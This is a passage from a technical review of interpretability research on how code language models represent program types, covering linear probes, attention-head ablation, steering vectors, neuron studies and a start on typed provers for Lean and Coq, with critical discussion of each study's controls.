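The value 30328 is an `int`, so `n` is an `int` too. An `int` has no length, which rules out `f_b`. The missing letter is therefore `a`, and `y` is an `int`. In the Java counterpart, the two functions swap names, so the answer is `b`. The Java program also declares its types explicitly, as in `int n = 666`.

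The two candidate functions always take arguments of different types. The script also makes all pairs of argument and result types equally common, so the argument's type doesn't help predict the result's type.

Gorgone and Carcassi tested two code models from 2023, SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters, 24 layers) and CodeLlama (7 billion parameters, 32 layers). Both received the programs in fill-in-the-middle format, so each model has already processed the argument `n` when it reaches the final marker, where it has to supply the missing letter. For each layer, the researchers trained three linear probes on the vector at that marker to predict which function fits, the type of the argument, and the type of the result. In the example, the correct answers are `f_a`, `int` and `int`.

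The scores below are selectivities at the best layer, which the researchers chose on separate validation data. The random-label control stays close to chance, so accuracy is approximately the selectivity plus 12.5 points for the two type tasks, or plus 50 points for the choice of function.

### The argument's type is readable, the choice of function barely

| Trained and tested on | Model | Argument type (maximum 87.5) | Result type (maximum 87.5) | Choice of function (maximum 50) |
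|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | CodeLlama | 87 | 91 | 50 |
| Java | SantaCoder | 87 | 83 | 47 |
| Annotated Python | CodeLlama | 86 | 83 | 47 |
| Annotated Python | SantaCoder | 86 | 79 | 43 |
| Unannotated Python | CodeLlama | 84 | 44 | 12 |
| Unannotated Python | SantaCoder | 85 | 40 | 4 |

Without the annotations, the probes identify the argument's type almost as well as before, about 97% of the time. But their accuracy on the choice of function falls from nearly perfect to 62% for CodeLlama and 54% for SantaCoder, where guessing gets 50%. The probes can read this choice when the vector contains it, because they do so in Java. In unannotated Python, then, the models seem to represent the type of `n` but seldom which function accepts it.

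The high scores on annotated code are weak evidence that the model represents types. In Java, the declaration `int y` comes immediately before the gap, so a probe for the result type can succeed even if the model has only copied `int`. The model can also choose the function by matching the type word in its signature to the one in the declaration of `n`. For types this simple, matching words gives the same answer as the rule for function calls. Only the unannotated programs require the model to work out from `x + 1` and `len(xs)` what each function accepts.

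The result-type scores of 44 and 40 correspond to accuracies of about 56% and 52%. That is well above the 12.5% for guessing, and it could suggest that the models often complete the inference. However, a simple calculation, which Gorgone and Carcassi don't make, shows that the score requires no choice of function. Suppose that a model works out the result types of both candidates and then picks one at random, and that the two result types are independent:

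```
both candidates have the same result type:   1/8 of programs, always right
they have different result types:            7/8 of programs, right half the time

accuracy = 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56.25%
```

The study's example belongs to the first group because adding 1 to an `int` and taking a length both give an `int`. The calculation doesn't rule out that the models choose. The probes' errors on unannotated code often involve the type of a list's elements, which suggests that some information about the result is missing.

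Ambiguous programs could also explain the near-failure on the choice of function, a possibility Gorgone and Carcassi don't discuss. Two functions can have different input types in the generator's records and still accept the same argument once the annotations are gone. For instance, `len(xs)` works for a string and for every kind of list. If one candidate returns a string's length and the other returns a list's length plus one, the unannotated code doesn't show which one the generator recorded as taking a string. If many programs were like this, even a perfect reasoner would score well below 50. Running every program with each of its two candidates would show how often the wrong one fails.

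### Transfer in both directions

To test transfer, Gorgone and Carcassi took a probe trained on one version of the programs and applied it to another without further training:

| Trained on | Tested on | Argument type, CodeLlama | Argument type, SantaCoder | Result type, CodeLlama | Result type, SantaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannotated Python | Java | 47 | 73 | 45 | 53 |
| Java | Unannotated Python | 73 | 64 | 4 | 15 |
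| Annotated Python | Java | 61 | 48 | 84 | 77 |
| Java | Annotated Python | 77 | 68 | 45 | 70 |
| Unannotated Python | Annotated Python | 83 | 86 | 74 | 54 |
| Annotated Python | Unannotated Python | 82 | 73 | 20 | 17 |

Probes for the argument's type transfer in every direction, though not equally well. The first row matters most because its probes were trained on code without written types. SantaCoder's probe still identifies about 85% of argument types in Java, and CodeLlama's about 60%. Gorgone and Carcassi conclude that the written types in Java correspond to a signal the models already produce from untyped code.

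Probes for the result type transfer much less evenly. The Java probe for CodeLlama scores 4 on unannotated Python, an accuracy of about 16%, and the one for SantaCoder scores 15. A likely reason is that the Java probes rely on the declared type of `y`, which unannotated Python doesn't have. Probes trained on unannotated Python do at least as well on Java as on Python.

The same pattern is stronger for the choice of function. CodeLlama's probe trained on unannotated Python scores 12 on such code and 29 on Java, and SantaCoder's scores 4 on unannotated Python and 16 on Java. Despite the weak training signal, the probes evidently found a direction that separates the two candidates, and it works better on programs where the models have computed the choice. This is some evidence that the models represent the choice similarly in both languages but rarely compute it without annotations.

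Before these probes, *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Statistical Type Inference* (2021) introduced Plato, a method that trains a type predictor on labelled code in Python or TypeScript and adapts it to the other language. Plato is designed to learn features that transfer. Gorgone and Carcassi, by contrast, left the code models unchanged, so any common structure their probes found was already in the models. Lucchetti and Guha also found transfer between Python and TypeScript, using steering vectors instead of probes.

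### Where in the model the signal peaks

Probes for both type tasks work best at layers 11 to 13 of SantaCoder's 24 and layers 14 to 18 of CodeLlama's 32. In unannotated Python, the argument's type is most readable at layer 11 in SantaCoder and 16 in CodeLlama, and the result type slightly later, at layers 12 and 18. One would expect this order if the model used the argument's type to work out the result type. In Java, CodeLlama's result type peaks at layer 14, before the argument's type at 16, which could happen if the model copies the result type from the declaration. But differences of one or two layers are weak evidence of the order of computation, since a layer can be best by a small margin.

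Other models may process types at different depths. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared the neurons that respond to grammatical constructs, such as loops and imports, in Python and Rust. In both languages, the signal specific to these constructs was clearest around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. One model used some of the same neurons for both languages in six of seven pairs of equivalent constructs, and the other did so in all seven.

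Wilam also found that in Qwen, nine Rust keywords used to define types and their shared behaviour activate similar sets of neurons. The average overlap between two keywords' sets was 0.535, where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.112 for randomly chosen groups of keywords. This shows that the model represents these keywords as related, but not that it represents the type of a variable.

### Misleading names

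For a further test, Gorgone and Carcassi gave every variable a name containing a wrong type, so that an `int` might be called `var_float`. They drew the wrong type at random from the other seven and renamed functions in the same way to contradict their result types. The probes were still the ones trained on ordinary random names. For unannotated Python, selectivity changed as follows:

| Task | CodeLlama, random names | CodeLlama, misleading names | SantaCoder, random names | SantaCoder, misleading names |
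|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument type | 84 | 61 | 85 | 76 |
| Result type | 44 | 32 | 40 | 32 |
| Choice of function | 12 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Probes for the argument's type are still about 74% accurate for CodeLlama and 89% for SantaCoder. A predictor that followed the names would always be wrong, so most of the type information must come from elsewhere. Still, CodeLlama's error rate rises from about 3% to 26%. Errors increase even in Java, where the declaration states the correct type. Selectivity for the argument falls from 87 to 74 for CodeLlama and to 71 for SantaCoder. Transfer can decline more, as when CodeLlama's Java probe drops from 77 to 36 on annotated Python.

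The names may have misled the models, but some of the errors may come from the probes. The probes were trained on programs whose names carried no information about types, and none of those names looked like `var_float`. The new names could shift the vectors in ways that change the probe's output without affecting what the model does next. Gorgone and Carcassi didn't train a new probe on the misleadingly named programs. Doing so would help to separate these effects, as would a test with unfamiliar but harmless names such as `var_blue`.

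With the misleading names, SantaCoder's probe more often mistakes `int` for `float`, CodeLlama's probe mistakes `float` for `int`, and both mix up different kinds of list. Strings remain comparatively easy to identify. Because the misleading types were random, a probe that followed them would spread its errors evenly over the seven wrong types. The new names therefore seem to blur distinctions between similar types more than they make the probe predict the type they mention, although a misleading name could also have the most influence where two types are already hard to tell apart.

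### How much the written value gives away

The strongest result, the readable argument type, may depend only on clues such as the digits in `n = 30328`. The form of a written value is enough to identify all eight types:

```
quotation marks               → str
True or False                 → bool
digits with a decimal point   → float
digits without one            → int
several of these in a list    → list of that type
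```

A type checker starts from the same rules, so a model that has learned them has learned something about types. But the model then only has to carry the form of the value to the final marker, without combining any types. Gorgone and Carcassi don't raise this objection, compare their probes with a simple classifier that reads the surrounding tokens, or test an untrained model. A harder version of the task would use arguments such as `n = len(text) / 2`, which is a `float` although the code contains no decimal point.

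A probe could transfer to Java by relying on surface syntax, since numbers and quoted strings look much the same in both languages. Lists are a better test because a list written `["a", "b"]` in Python is written `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java, so a probe that relied on square brackets to identify lists would fail. SantaCoder's transferred probes still separate most list types from each other and from the basic types, with only a modest increase in errors. This is better evidence of a common representation than success on integers, although the quotation marks inside lists of strings are the same in both languages.

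The selectivity of 91 for CodeLlama's result type in Java exceeds the maximum of 87.5 that Gorgone and Carcassi state. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the control probe must have scored 9% or less. With 22,500 programs in each test set, a control on evenly distributed random labels should stay within half a point of 12.5%. Probably the figure is a misprint or something went wrong with that control. This problem doesn't affect the results for unannotated Python.

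The probes read the vector at a marker. In an early version of the experiment, the software split CodeLlama's marker into four tokens, so the model never received it in the form it was trained on. Gorgone and Carcassi corrected this after reviewers asked about tokenisation, and CodeLlama's scores improved. Low scores can therefore be due to the set-up as much as the model. The study also covers only two fairly small models from 2023, and it is unknown whether newer ones choose the function more reliably in unannotated code.

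### A related probe with stronger controls

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev et al., October 2026) includes several of the missing controls, though it probes for eleven roles that variables play in programs rather than for their types. For example, in a loop that adds up prices, `i = i + 1` makes `i` a "stepper", because its values are predictable from the start, while `total = total + price` makes `total` a "gatherer". Both lines are additions, so the model has to track where the added value comes from to distinguish the two roles.

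Vasson and colleagues tested five models, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, on human-written code. They paired each variable that had a role with a similar one that didn't, and measured how often a probe scored the variable with the role higher. The probes averaged about 91%, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also gave the variables neutral names in a sample of 100 pairs for each role. The probes' scores fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to about 88%. On the same sample, a classifier that read the surrounding code as plain text fell from 74% to 72%, and one that read only the variable's name fell from 60% to 49%. The probes therefore detected something that these simpler classifiers missed, and it depended little on the variable's own name. Comments and the names of other variables stayed the same, so some natural-language clues remained.

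In another test, Vasson and colleagues made small edits that removed a variable's role. The probes scored the original program higher than the edited one in 81% to 88% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain-text classifier. But in yes-or-no classification, the probes still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables. A similar test for types would change `n = 30328` to `n = "30328"`, or change what one of the candidate functions does, and check whether the predicted function changes.

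### Readable information and the model's own use of it

Gorgone and Carcassi acknowledge that their probes can't show whether the models use the type information when writing code. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, describes this limit for probes in general.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied transformers that had learned to find a particular digit of a number N written in base B. The standard formula divides N by a power of B, and a linear probe could read that power perfectly at layer 0, before most of the network had run. The study treats this as evidence that the power is accessible and uses a separate causal test to find out whether the model follows the formula.

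Vasson and colleagues tried to change their models' behaviour, with little success. While a model wrote short programs, they added directions associated with particular roles to its activations. In Gemma 2 2B, this produced the intended role in only 10% to 19% of the cases where it had been missing. Removing such directions made 41 of 91 roles disappear, but only two of the 41 affected programs passed their tests. Across the three models they tested this way, role changes in programs that passed were not clearly more frequent than with random directions.

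## Changing activations: attention heads and steering vectors

Vasson and colleagues could read a variable's role from a model's activations but could rarely use that information to change the model's output. Two interventions on types had larger effects. One switched off attention heads that copy declared types to the places where a program mentions a variable. The other added a vector to the residual stream, which corrected many of the models' wrong type predictions.

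### Heads that copy a declared type

An attention head moves information between positions in two steps. First it gives every token up to the current one a weight:

```
weight of token j for token i = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_j′ exp(q_i · k_j′ / √d)
```

The head computes q_i from the residual stream at token i and k_j from the stream at token j, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The weights add up to 1. The head also computes another vector from the stream at each token j and adds the weighted sum of these vectors to the stream at token i. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes this as reading from earlier tokens and writing to the current one.

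North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, in *Beyond Syntax* (2025), looked for heads that do this with types. They presented *Beyond Syntax* in May 2025 at ICSE, a software-engineering conference, in a track for new ideas and early results. The three languages they used declare a variable in different ways:

```
Python:   x: int = 5
Java:     int x = 5;
Go:       var x int = 5
```

They generated programs in each language and checked which token each head gave the most weight when the current token was a variable's name. A head qualified only if that token was the variable's type in every example, in all three languages. Three general language models, Llama 2 7B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J 6B, all had such heads. In one illustration, a single head in Pythia gives the most weight to the correct type for each of three variables in Python, Java and Go.

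In Python and Go, the type comes after the name, and these models process text from left to right, so the head can find the type only when the name occurs again. If the program declares several variables, the head also needs information about which type word belongs to which name. North and colleagues think that earlier layers supply this by processing each language's syntax.

A type checker does something similar when it looks up a variable in Γ, its list of known types. Applying the rule for function calls requires this lookup, but it is the easy part. Inferring a type takes more than copying a written `int`, and unannotated Python has no type word to copy.

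A large attention weight also doesn't show what a head contributes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that attention patterns in general are correlations, useful for forming hypotheses that researchers then have to test by ablation. North and colleagues first trained probes on the heads' output, and these identified the variable's type perfectly. Probes trained on one language also worked on the other two. Probes trained on the residual stream just after these heads did almost as well.

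North and colleagues conclude from the transfer that the models represent types in a way that doesn't depend on the language. A simpler possible explanation is that the probes recognised copied type names, which are similar across the languages. Python, Java and Go all write `int` for whole numbers, and they call strings `str`, `String` and `string` respectively. The probes also had a hidden layer, and the paper doesn't report a random-label control to show how much they could memorise.

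### What happened without these heads

For the ablation, North and colleagues set the output of all the type-copying heads to zero and ran the rest of the model as usual. They then applied the residual-stream probes they had already trained. These are some of the accuracies before and after:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Llama 2 7B | GPT-J 6B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Python | 1.00 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 0.30 | 1.00 → 0.44 |
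| Python | Java | 1.00 → 0.65 | 1.00 → 0.45 | 0.97 → 0.50 |
| Java | Python | 1.00 → 0.45 | 1.00 → 0.25 | 0.85 → 0.28 |
| Java | Java | 1.00 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.98 |
| Go | Go | 1.00 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.91 |

Accuracy fell from about 95% to 45%, averaged over every combination in which the training and test languages differ. North and colleagues conclude that the ablation removed type information from the variable's position.

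The Java results don't fit that conclusion. After the ablation, Pythia's Java probe still identified 98% of the types in Java programs, so the information was still there. The Python probe scored only 50% on the same vectors. These heads may supply the type in a form common to the three languages, while other parts of the model supply it in a form specific to Java. Training new probes on the ablated models would show how much type information remains in each language.

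North and colleagues speculate that the models convert all code into something like Python internally, which would explain why the ablation hurt the Python probes most. Word order is a simpler possible explanation for Java. The type comes directly before the name, so any head that copies the previous token would still supply it after the ablation. But this doesn't explain Go, where the type follows the name and two of the three models kept most of their accuracy.

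The exact figures may also be imprecise, because the test sets seem small. After ablation, all eighteen accuracies for Llama 2 and GPT-J are multiples of 0.05, which suggests test sets of about 20 examples. If so, the difference between 0.55 and 0.45 is two examples.

The study lacks a comparison with other heads. Switching off any group of heads changes the residual stream, and a probe trained on normal vectors may fail on altered ones for reasons unrelated to types. North and colleagues don't report ablating random heads. An experiment by Wilam shows why this matters. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, he switched off the neurons specific to a Python construct and, for comparison, the same number of random neurons. He measured how much more this lowered the log-probability of the right token when the keyword had its grammatical role than when it stood in a string, a comment or a variable name:

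| Construct | Neurons switched off | Effect of specific neurons | Effect of random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| `import` | 72 | −0.054 | −0.007 |
| `try` | 473 | −0.053 | +0.066 |
| `while` | 299 | −0.051 | +0.042 |
| `assert` | 176 | −0.032 | +0.004 |
| `break` | 362 | −0.032 | −0.066 |

The specific neurons had a larger effect than random ones for the first four constructs, but for `break` the random neurons had twice the effect of the specific ones. Without the last column, the result for `break` would have looked as good as the one for `assert`. All of these effects are small, since a change of −0.054 in log-probability lowers a probability by about 5% of its value.

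North and colleagues also used only probes to measure the effect of the ablation, so it is unknown whether the models write worse code without these heads. One could test this by ending a program that declares `x: str` with `x.` and checking whether the ablated model is less likely than the original to continue with a string method such as `upper`.

### Editing programs until the model errs

Lucchetti and Guha measured models' output. In the 2024 version of their paper, they tested StarCoderBase 1B and 7B. The version published in November 2025, at a workshop on interpreting neural networks, adds Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, CodeLlama Instruct 7B and Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B.

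They start with real Python and TypeScript files that pass a type checker, and remove one annotation that the model can predict correctly. They then apply random edits one at a time, asking the model for the type after each, until it gets the type wrong. This gives them a pair of programs with the same correct answer, one that the model solves and one that it doesn't.

A small program, similar to one of theirs, illustrates the edits. The model has to supply the type of `amount`, marked here with `?`:

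```python
class Circle:
    def __init__(self, radius):
        self.radius = radius

def grow(c: Circle, amount: ?):
    c.radius = c.radius + amount
```

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Rename a function's argument | `amount` becomes `tmp` |
| Rename a type defined in the program | `Circle` becomes `Type0` |
| Rename a built-in type | The program defines a new name for `int` and uses that |
| Remove another annotation | `c: Circle` becomes `c` |

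Some of the edits remove legitimate evidence about which type the developer wrote. Lucchetti and Guha describe the edits as irrelevant to the meaning of the program, and they are right that the program runs as before. But as with `width` in the `area` function, the typing rules alone don't determine which type the developer chose. If the developer wrote `float`, `int` and `str` would pass the checker too.

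In one example from their data, a constructor with about 70 lines of context has a parameter `config` of type `dict`. When they renamed the parameter `__tmp0`, the model predicted `Repository`, a type that doesn't exist. The class extends `RepositoryBackend`, so the model may have based its prediction on the nearest suggestive word once the name `config` was gone.

### A vector made from average differences

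For each pair, Lucchetti and Guha run the model on both programs and save the residual stream at the last token before the type. If A_ℓ(p⁺) is the vector at layer ℓ for the program that the model solves and A_ℓ(p⁻) the one for the edited program, the steering vector for that layer is the average difference over all pairs in the dataset D:

```
v_ℓ = (1 / |D|) · Σ ( A_ℓ(p⁺) − A_ℓ(p⁻) )
```

An invented example with vectors of two numbers shows what the averaging does:

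| Pair | Solved program | Edited program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (0, 4) | (−2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Average | | | (2, 0) |

The first number changes in the same way in both pairs, so it remains, while the second changes in opposite directions and cancels out. In the real experiment, the pairs have many different correct types. The 2024 version allowed each type at most 25 times in datasets of up to 2,000 pairs, so anything in the vector that specifically favours `str` or `dict` should largely cancel. This leaves whatever the solved programs have in common and the edited ones lack.

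Lucchetti and Guha steer the model on an edited program that they didn't use to build the vector. They add v_ℓ to the stream at the last token, then let the later layers run. They add the same vector for every program, so it can't contain the correct type for each one. If the model now writes `dict` for one program and `float` for another, the difference has to come from the programs, and the steering can't be working just by raising the score of one particular type.

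### How many errors steering repaired

The test sets contain only programs that the model gets wrong, so accuracy without steering is zero. In the published experiments, each test set has 100 programs, and no type is the correct answer more than four times. On TypeScript, steering repaired 50% to 60% of the errors, depending on the model, when Lucchetti and Guha used all kinds of edits, and up to 80% when they only renamed types.

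The 2024 version gives more detailed figures and compares them with a random vector. These are the percentages of errors repaired in StarCoderBase-1B:

| Edits | Python: Python vector | Python: TypeScript vector | Python: random vector | TypeScript: TypeScript vector | TypeScript: Python vector | TypeScript: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 90 | 85 | 10 | 75 | 77 | 11 |
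| Removed annotations | 48 | 38 | 20 | 41 | 36 | 31 |
| Renamed variables | 24 | 24 | 17 | 29 | 20 | 26 |
| All edits | 36 | 27 | 16 | 51 | 34 | 11 |

Even a random vector repairs some errors. Lucchetti and Guha suggest that any disturbance might activate a backup mechanism elsewhere in the model. Their test sets could also explain it. They stopped editing each program at the first edit that caused an error, so in many programs the model may give the wrong type only a slightly higher probability than the right one, and adding almost any vector will sometimes reverse the order.

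Steering should therefore be compared with the random vector, and its advantage depends heavily on the edit. With renamed types in Python, steering repaired 90% of the errors and the random vector repaired 10%. With renamed variables, the figures were 24% and 17%. For TypeScript they were 29% and 26%, a difference that could be due to chance in a test set of 539 programs. The larger StarCoderBase model shows the same pattern in Python, with 84% against 7% for renamed types and 20% against 11% for renamed variables.

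Steering worked best in the later middle layers of all five models. For the 2024 results, Lucchetti and Guha steered layers 10 to 14 of the 24 in StarCoderBase-1B and layers 19 to 23 of the 42 in the larger model. The first range overlaps with the layers where Gorgone and Carcassi could most easily read types from SantaCoder using probes. Steering one layer was almost enough to repair errors caused by renaming types, but errors caused by removing annotations required steering several adjacent layers. Lucchetti and Guha take this as a sign that the model computes its prediction over several layers.

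They also compared steering with two other ways of improving the predictions. In the 2024 version, they fine-tuned StarCoderBase-1B on Python programs with renamed types, and within one pass through the data the fine-tuned model was about as accurate as the steered one. They had expected fine-tuning to show the best achievable result, but they tried it only on renamed types, the edit for which steering works best. Fine-tuning might do much better on renamed variables, where steering repaired at most 29% of the errors. If so, steering misses something the model could use.

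The published version compares steering with a prompt that includes two examples of edited programs with correct answers. The examples almost always helped less than steering did. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because steering's score is the best across all the layers tried, and on test sets of 100 programs the best of many scores is partly luck.

### Transfer between Python and TypeScript

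Lucchetti and Guha found that a steering vector from one language works nearly as well on the other, and concluded that the models use the same mechanism to predict types in both languages. In the published version, the two vectors have comparable accuracy for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B.

The table above supports this for renamed types, where switching to the other language's vector lowers the repair rate by at most five points, but supports it less for the other edits. With all edits combined, the TypeScript vector beats the random vector by 11 points on Python, while the Python vector beats it by 20. On TypeScript programs with renamed variables, the Python vector repaired fewer errors than the random one.

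Even good transfer doesn't show that the models apply the same typing rules in both languages. In both Python and TypeScript, an annotation is a name, a colon and a type, so a vector that makes the model more likely to write a type after a colon would help in either. Gorgone and Carcassi tested their probes on a harder transfer, to Java, which puts the type before the name.

### Restored inference, or a signal that a type belongs here

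Lucchetti and Guha consider two explanations for the errors. The models may never have learned a robust way to predict types and rely instead on features of the text, or they may have learned one that fails to activate when the code looks strange. Lucchetti and Guha argue for the second, because the models predict the right types again after the addition of a vector that doesn't contain the answers.

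On a more modest reading, the vector only signals that the model should write a type at this position. The 2024 version comes close to this reading when it attributes the errors to the model's failure "to identify the inference task". Given the signal, the model would choose a type as it normally does, which might be by something like the typing rules or by names.

Several findings fit the modest reading, which predicts that one vector should work for many types and for both languages. Other work also shows that vectors of this kind can make a model favor one sort of text over another. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, used the same method of average differences on three code models. Their vectors made the models much more likely to use a particular programming language or library, often even when the prompt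 asked for the alternative.

The errors that steering fails to repair suggest the same conclusion. A wrong answer can still pass the type checker, as when a model writes `any`, or `dict` where the developer wrote `Config`. Across all 70 combinations of model, language and edit, Lucchetti and Guha found that steering repaired fewer errors when more of the wrong answers had passed the checker before steering (correlation −0.687). They conclude that the vector switches type prediction on without making it more precise. A signal that only prompts the model to write some type would have this effect, because a model that has written `any` has already done so. However, a vector that restored real type inference would often fail on these programs too, since the typing rules don't favor `Config` if `dict` also passes. The correlation is also between averages for whole test sets, so it doesn't show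 directly which individual errors steering repaired.

Two observations count against the modest reading. In the `config` example, the wrong answer was `Repository`, which has the form of a class name, so the model was apparently already predicting a type, but the wrong one. Also, if the models lacked only a signal, two worked examples in the prompt should have supplied it, but they helped little. This second observation is fairly weak evidence, because models of this size don't always make good use of examples.

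When Lucchetti and Guha rename only types, the variable names stay the same. A model that predicted `dict` from the name `config` would still have that clue, and steering could bring its answer back. When they rename variables, they remove such clues, and steering hardly beats a random vector. This pattern fits the idea that the mechanism that steering restores relies largely on names. It also fits a model that uses names only where the typing rules leave a choice, because without them the developer's exact annotation can be impossible to recover. The results don't distinguish these cases, but they give little support to the claim that the mechanism is robust to misleading or missing names.

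Memorization could also contribute to the steering effect. Lucchetti and Guha note that most of the models had the original files in their training data. The vector comes from the difference between these files and edited versions that the models have probably never seen, so it may partly represent familiarity. Adding it could then help a model recall the original annotation from the many lines that the edits left unchanged.

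### Experiments that could separate the readings

One check needs only the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. If z is a token's score, the model's preference between two types depends only on the difference between their scores:

```
log( P(str) / P(int) ) = z_str − z_int
```

A vector that did nothing except ask for a type would raise the scores of all types by about the same amount, and this difference would stay the same. Suppose the correct answer is `str`, and the edited program has led the model to prefer a value, `0`:

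| Candidate | Score before steering | After a signal that only asks for a type | After restored inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `0` | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `int` | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| `str` | 1 | 3 | 4 |

With the signal alone, the model switches from `0` to `int`, which is still wrong. Such a signal can repair an error only if the correct type already scored highest among the types. An experimenter could therefore count how many repaired programs met this condition before steering. If nearly all did, the modest reading would be enough to explain the results.

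A complementary test would build a vector for the signal directly. In Python, a parameter can be followed by a type (`s: str`) or a default value (`s=""`). The experimenter could prepare many programs in two versions, one with the gap after the colon and one with the gap after the equals sign, and average the differences in activations. This vector would represent the need for a type and contain no information about which edits lead to errors. If it repaired as many errors as Lucchetti and Guha's vector, the signal would be enough to explain their results, but if it repaired few, their vector must contain something more.

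Suppose their vector did turn out to change the order of the types. It would still be unclear whether the model was following typing rules or names. A version of the earlier `check` function with a misleading parameter name sets the two against each other:

```python
def check(k: Callable[[int], str], text: ?):
    return palindrome(k(text))
```

The parameter's name suggests `str`, but `k` accepts only an `int`. A steered model that follows the typing rules should predict `int`, and if the experimenter changes the declaration of `k` to `Callable[[float], str]`, it should predict `float`. A model that follows names should predict `str` both times. A model could also get both answers right by copying the first type inside the brackets, perhaps using heads like those that North and colleagues found, so the test should include functions with several parameters and chains of two or three calls.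 The experimenter should write all the programs from scratch, so that the model cannot recall them from training, and should still compare the steering vector with a random one.

### Neurons and features for types

Neither experiment traces how a model computes the type from the code. The heads that North and colleagues found could be one part of the circuit that does this, and the layers that Lucchetti and Guha steered suggest where another part might be, but nobody has shown that the two are connected. Most recent work on the inner components of code models is about other properties of code.

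Wilam's study from July 2026 comes closest. He wrote 50 prompts for each grammatical construct and setting, varied everything except the construct, and kept only the neurons that were active in all of them. He then removed neurons that were also active when the keyword appeared in a string, a comment or a name, so the remaining neurons respond to the construct and not just to the keyword.

Wilam's tight Rust cluster in Qwen consists of `Enum`, `Send`, `Option`, `Iterator`, `Copy`, `Eq`, `Drop`, `Debug` and `ToString`. All but `Enum` and `Option` are traits, which in Rust describe what the values of a type can do. Since the nine have different grammatical roles, he argues that the model groups them by their function in the type system. But the cluster leaves out `Trait` itself and the traits `Default`, `Display` and `Hash`. These four are in a much looser group with `Let` and `Return`, where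 the average overlap is 0.199.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported probability of under 0.001 suggests. Wilam used a clustering method to suggest the groups, then tested on the same data whether each was tighter than random groups. Clustering selects tight groups, so some would pass this test even if the overlaps had arisen by chance. Still, the overlap of 0.535 is too high for chance alone to be a likely explanation. Wilam didn't detect the cluster in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. He also ran his ablations only on Python constructs in Qwen, so there is no evidence yet that Qwen uses the Rust cluster when it writes code.

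Studying single neurons can miss information that is spread across many of them, as evidently happened in Wilam's experiments. For constructs where he found fewer than about 20 neurons, switching those neurons off had no measurable effect, although probes could still identify the constructs more than 97% of the time.

A sparse autoencoder can help when a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to Python syntax, academic citations, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer one (eight times as long in that study) with only a few entries active at once. Ideally, each entry stands for one recognisable feature. The study used this method to look for features that indicate whether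 code is correct. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* studies the same question with a steering vector and reports a single direction for correctness in two models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Such a direction might overlap with types, since ill-typed code is usually incorrect, but it can't indicate which type an expression has. To find a representation of a specific type, one would look for a feature that is active on every expression of type `str`, whether it is a variable, a string literal or the result of a call. Replacing that feature with the corresponding one for `int` should then change which functions the model applies to the expression. Wilam instead proposes extending his method to Lean, whose constructs carry logical content.

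## How neural provers for Lean and Coq receive types

Types in Lean and Coq can express whole mathematical statements, so provers for these systems have more to learn about types than code models do. These provers vary widely in how much type information their designers put in the model's input, and what we can infer about the model from its proofs depends on that amount.

### Types that mention values

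The type `List ℕ` contains all lists of natural numbers, whatever their length. Lean and Coq also allow dependent types, which can mention values. `Vector ℕ 3`, for instance, contains only lists of exactly three natural numbers. Functions on vectors can then have types like these:

```
zeros  : (n : ℕ) → Vector ℕ n
append : Vector ℕ m → Vector ℕ n → Vector ℕ (m + n)
head   : Vector ℕ (n + 1) → ℕ
```

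`zeros 3` returns a vector of three zeros. `append` joins two vectors, and its type gives the result's length as the sum of their lengths. `head` returns the first element and accepts only vectors of length `n + 1`, where `n` is a natural number, so calling it on an empty vector is a type error. Python reports the corresponding mistake only when the program runs.

The rule for function calls becomes more general:

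```
Γ ⊢ f : (x : A) → B(x)        Γ ⊢ a : A
----------------------------------------
            Γ ⊢ f(a) : B(a)
```

B(x) is a type that may depend on x. If f is `zeros` and a is 3, then B(a) is `Vector ℕ 3`. If B doesn't depend on x, this is the same rule as before.

Comparing two types can take computation, or even a proof. Joining vectors of lengths 2 and 3 gives a `Vector ℕ (2 + 3)`, which the checker accepts as a `Vector ℕ 5` after doing the addition. But when m and n are unknown, it accepts a `Vector ℕ (m + n)` as a `Vector ℕ (n + m)` only with a proof that the sums are equal.

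The statement "P(n) holds for every number n" is also a type of this kind. A proof of it is a function that takes any n and returns a proof of P(n).

### From a theorem to a checked proof

*Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) uses a short theorem, `int.sub_ne_zero_of_ne`, to illustrate how Lean builds a proof. The theorem states that if two integers differ, their difference isn't zero. Its type is `∀ (a b : ℤ), a ≠ b → a - b ≠ 0`, where ∀ means "for all" and ℤ stands for the integers.

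The proof, in Lean 3, the version of the time, consists of three tactics, commands that each transform the proof state. The proof state consists of the goals still to prove, along with the variables and hypotheses available, each with its type:

| Tactic just applied | Goal | Available |
|---|---|---|
| None | `∀ (a b : ℤ), a ≠ b → a - b ≠ 0` | Nothing |
| `intros a b h hab` | `false` | `a b : ℤ`, `h : a ≠ b`, `hab : a - b = 0` |
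| `apply h` | `a = b` | The same |
| `apply int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab` | No goals left | |

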